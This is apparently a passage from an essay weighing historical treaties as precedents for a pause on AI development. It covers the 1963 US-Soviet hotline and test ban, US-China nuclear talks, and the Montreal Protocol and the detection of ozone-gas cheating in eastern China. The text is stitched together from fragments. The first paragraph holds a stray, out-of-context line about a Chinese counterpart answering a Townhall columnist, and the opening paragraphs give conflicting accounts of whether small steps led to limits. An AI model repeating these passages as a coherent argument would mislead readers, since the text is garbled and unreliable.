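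Small steps have sometimes come before real limits. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and President Kennedy announced that America would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The two countries signed the partial test ban that August. But the crisis had frightened both governments, and the hotline didn't produce the ban. Limits on their missiles didn't come until 1972. A Chinese counterpart in Beijing replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," when the Townhall columnist cited the superpowers' nuclear cooperation.

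Small steps between the United States and China on nuclear arms have not led to larger ones. In 1998 the two countries set up a presidential hotline and promised not to aim nuclear missiles at each other. They did not go on to limit warheads, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

The protection of the ozone layer is a more encouraging case, and Gan cites it as evidence that countries can reach such agreements. A 1985 convention committed governments to research and cooperation but limited nothing. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol began to restrict the gases that destroy ozone. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. China joined in 1991, after richer countries had set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for substitutes. It accepted a limit because others offered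 it money and time, not because it had caught up. But substitutes for the gases existed, and no country expected the gases to decide a war.

Monitoring worked too, without inspectors in Chinese factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2013, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell. But the scientists took about five years to notice the cheating, and in Gan's example, monitors of an AI pause would have twelve months at most.
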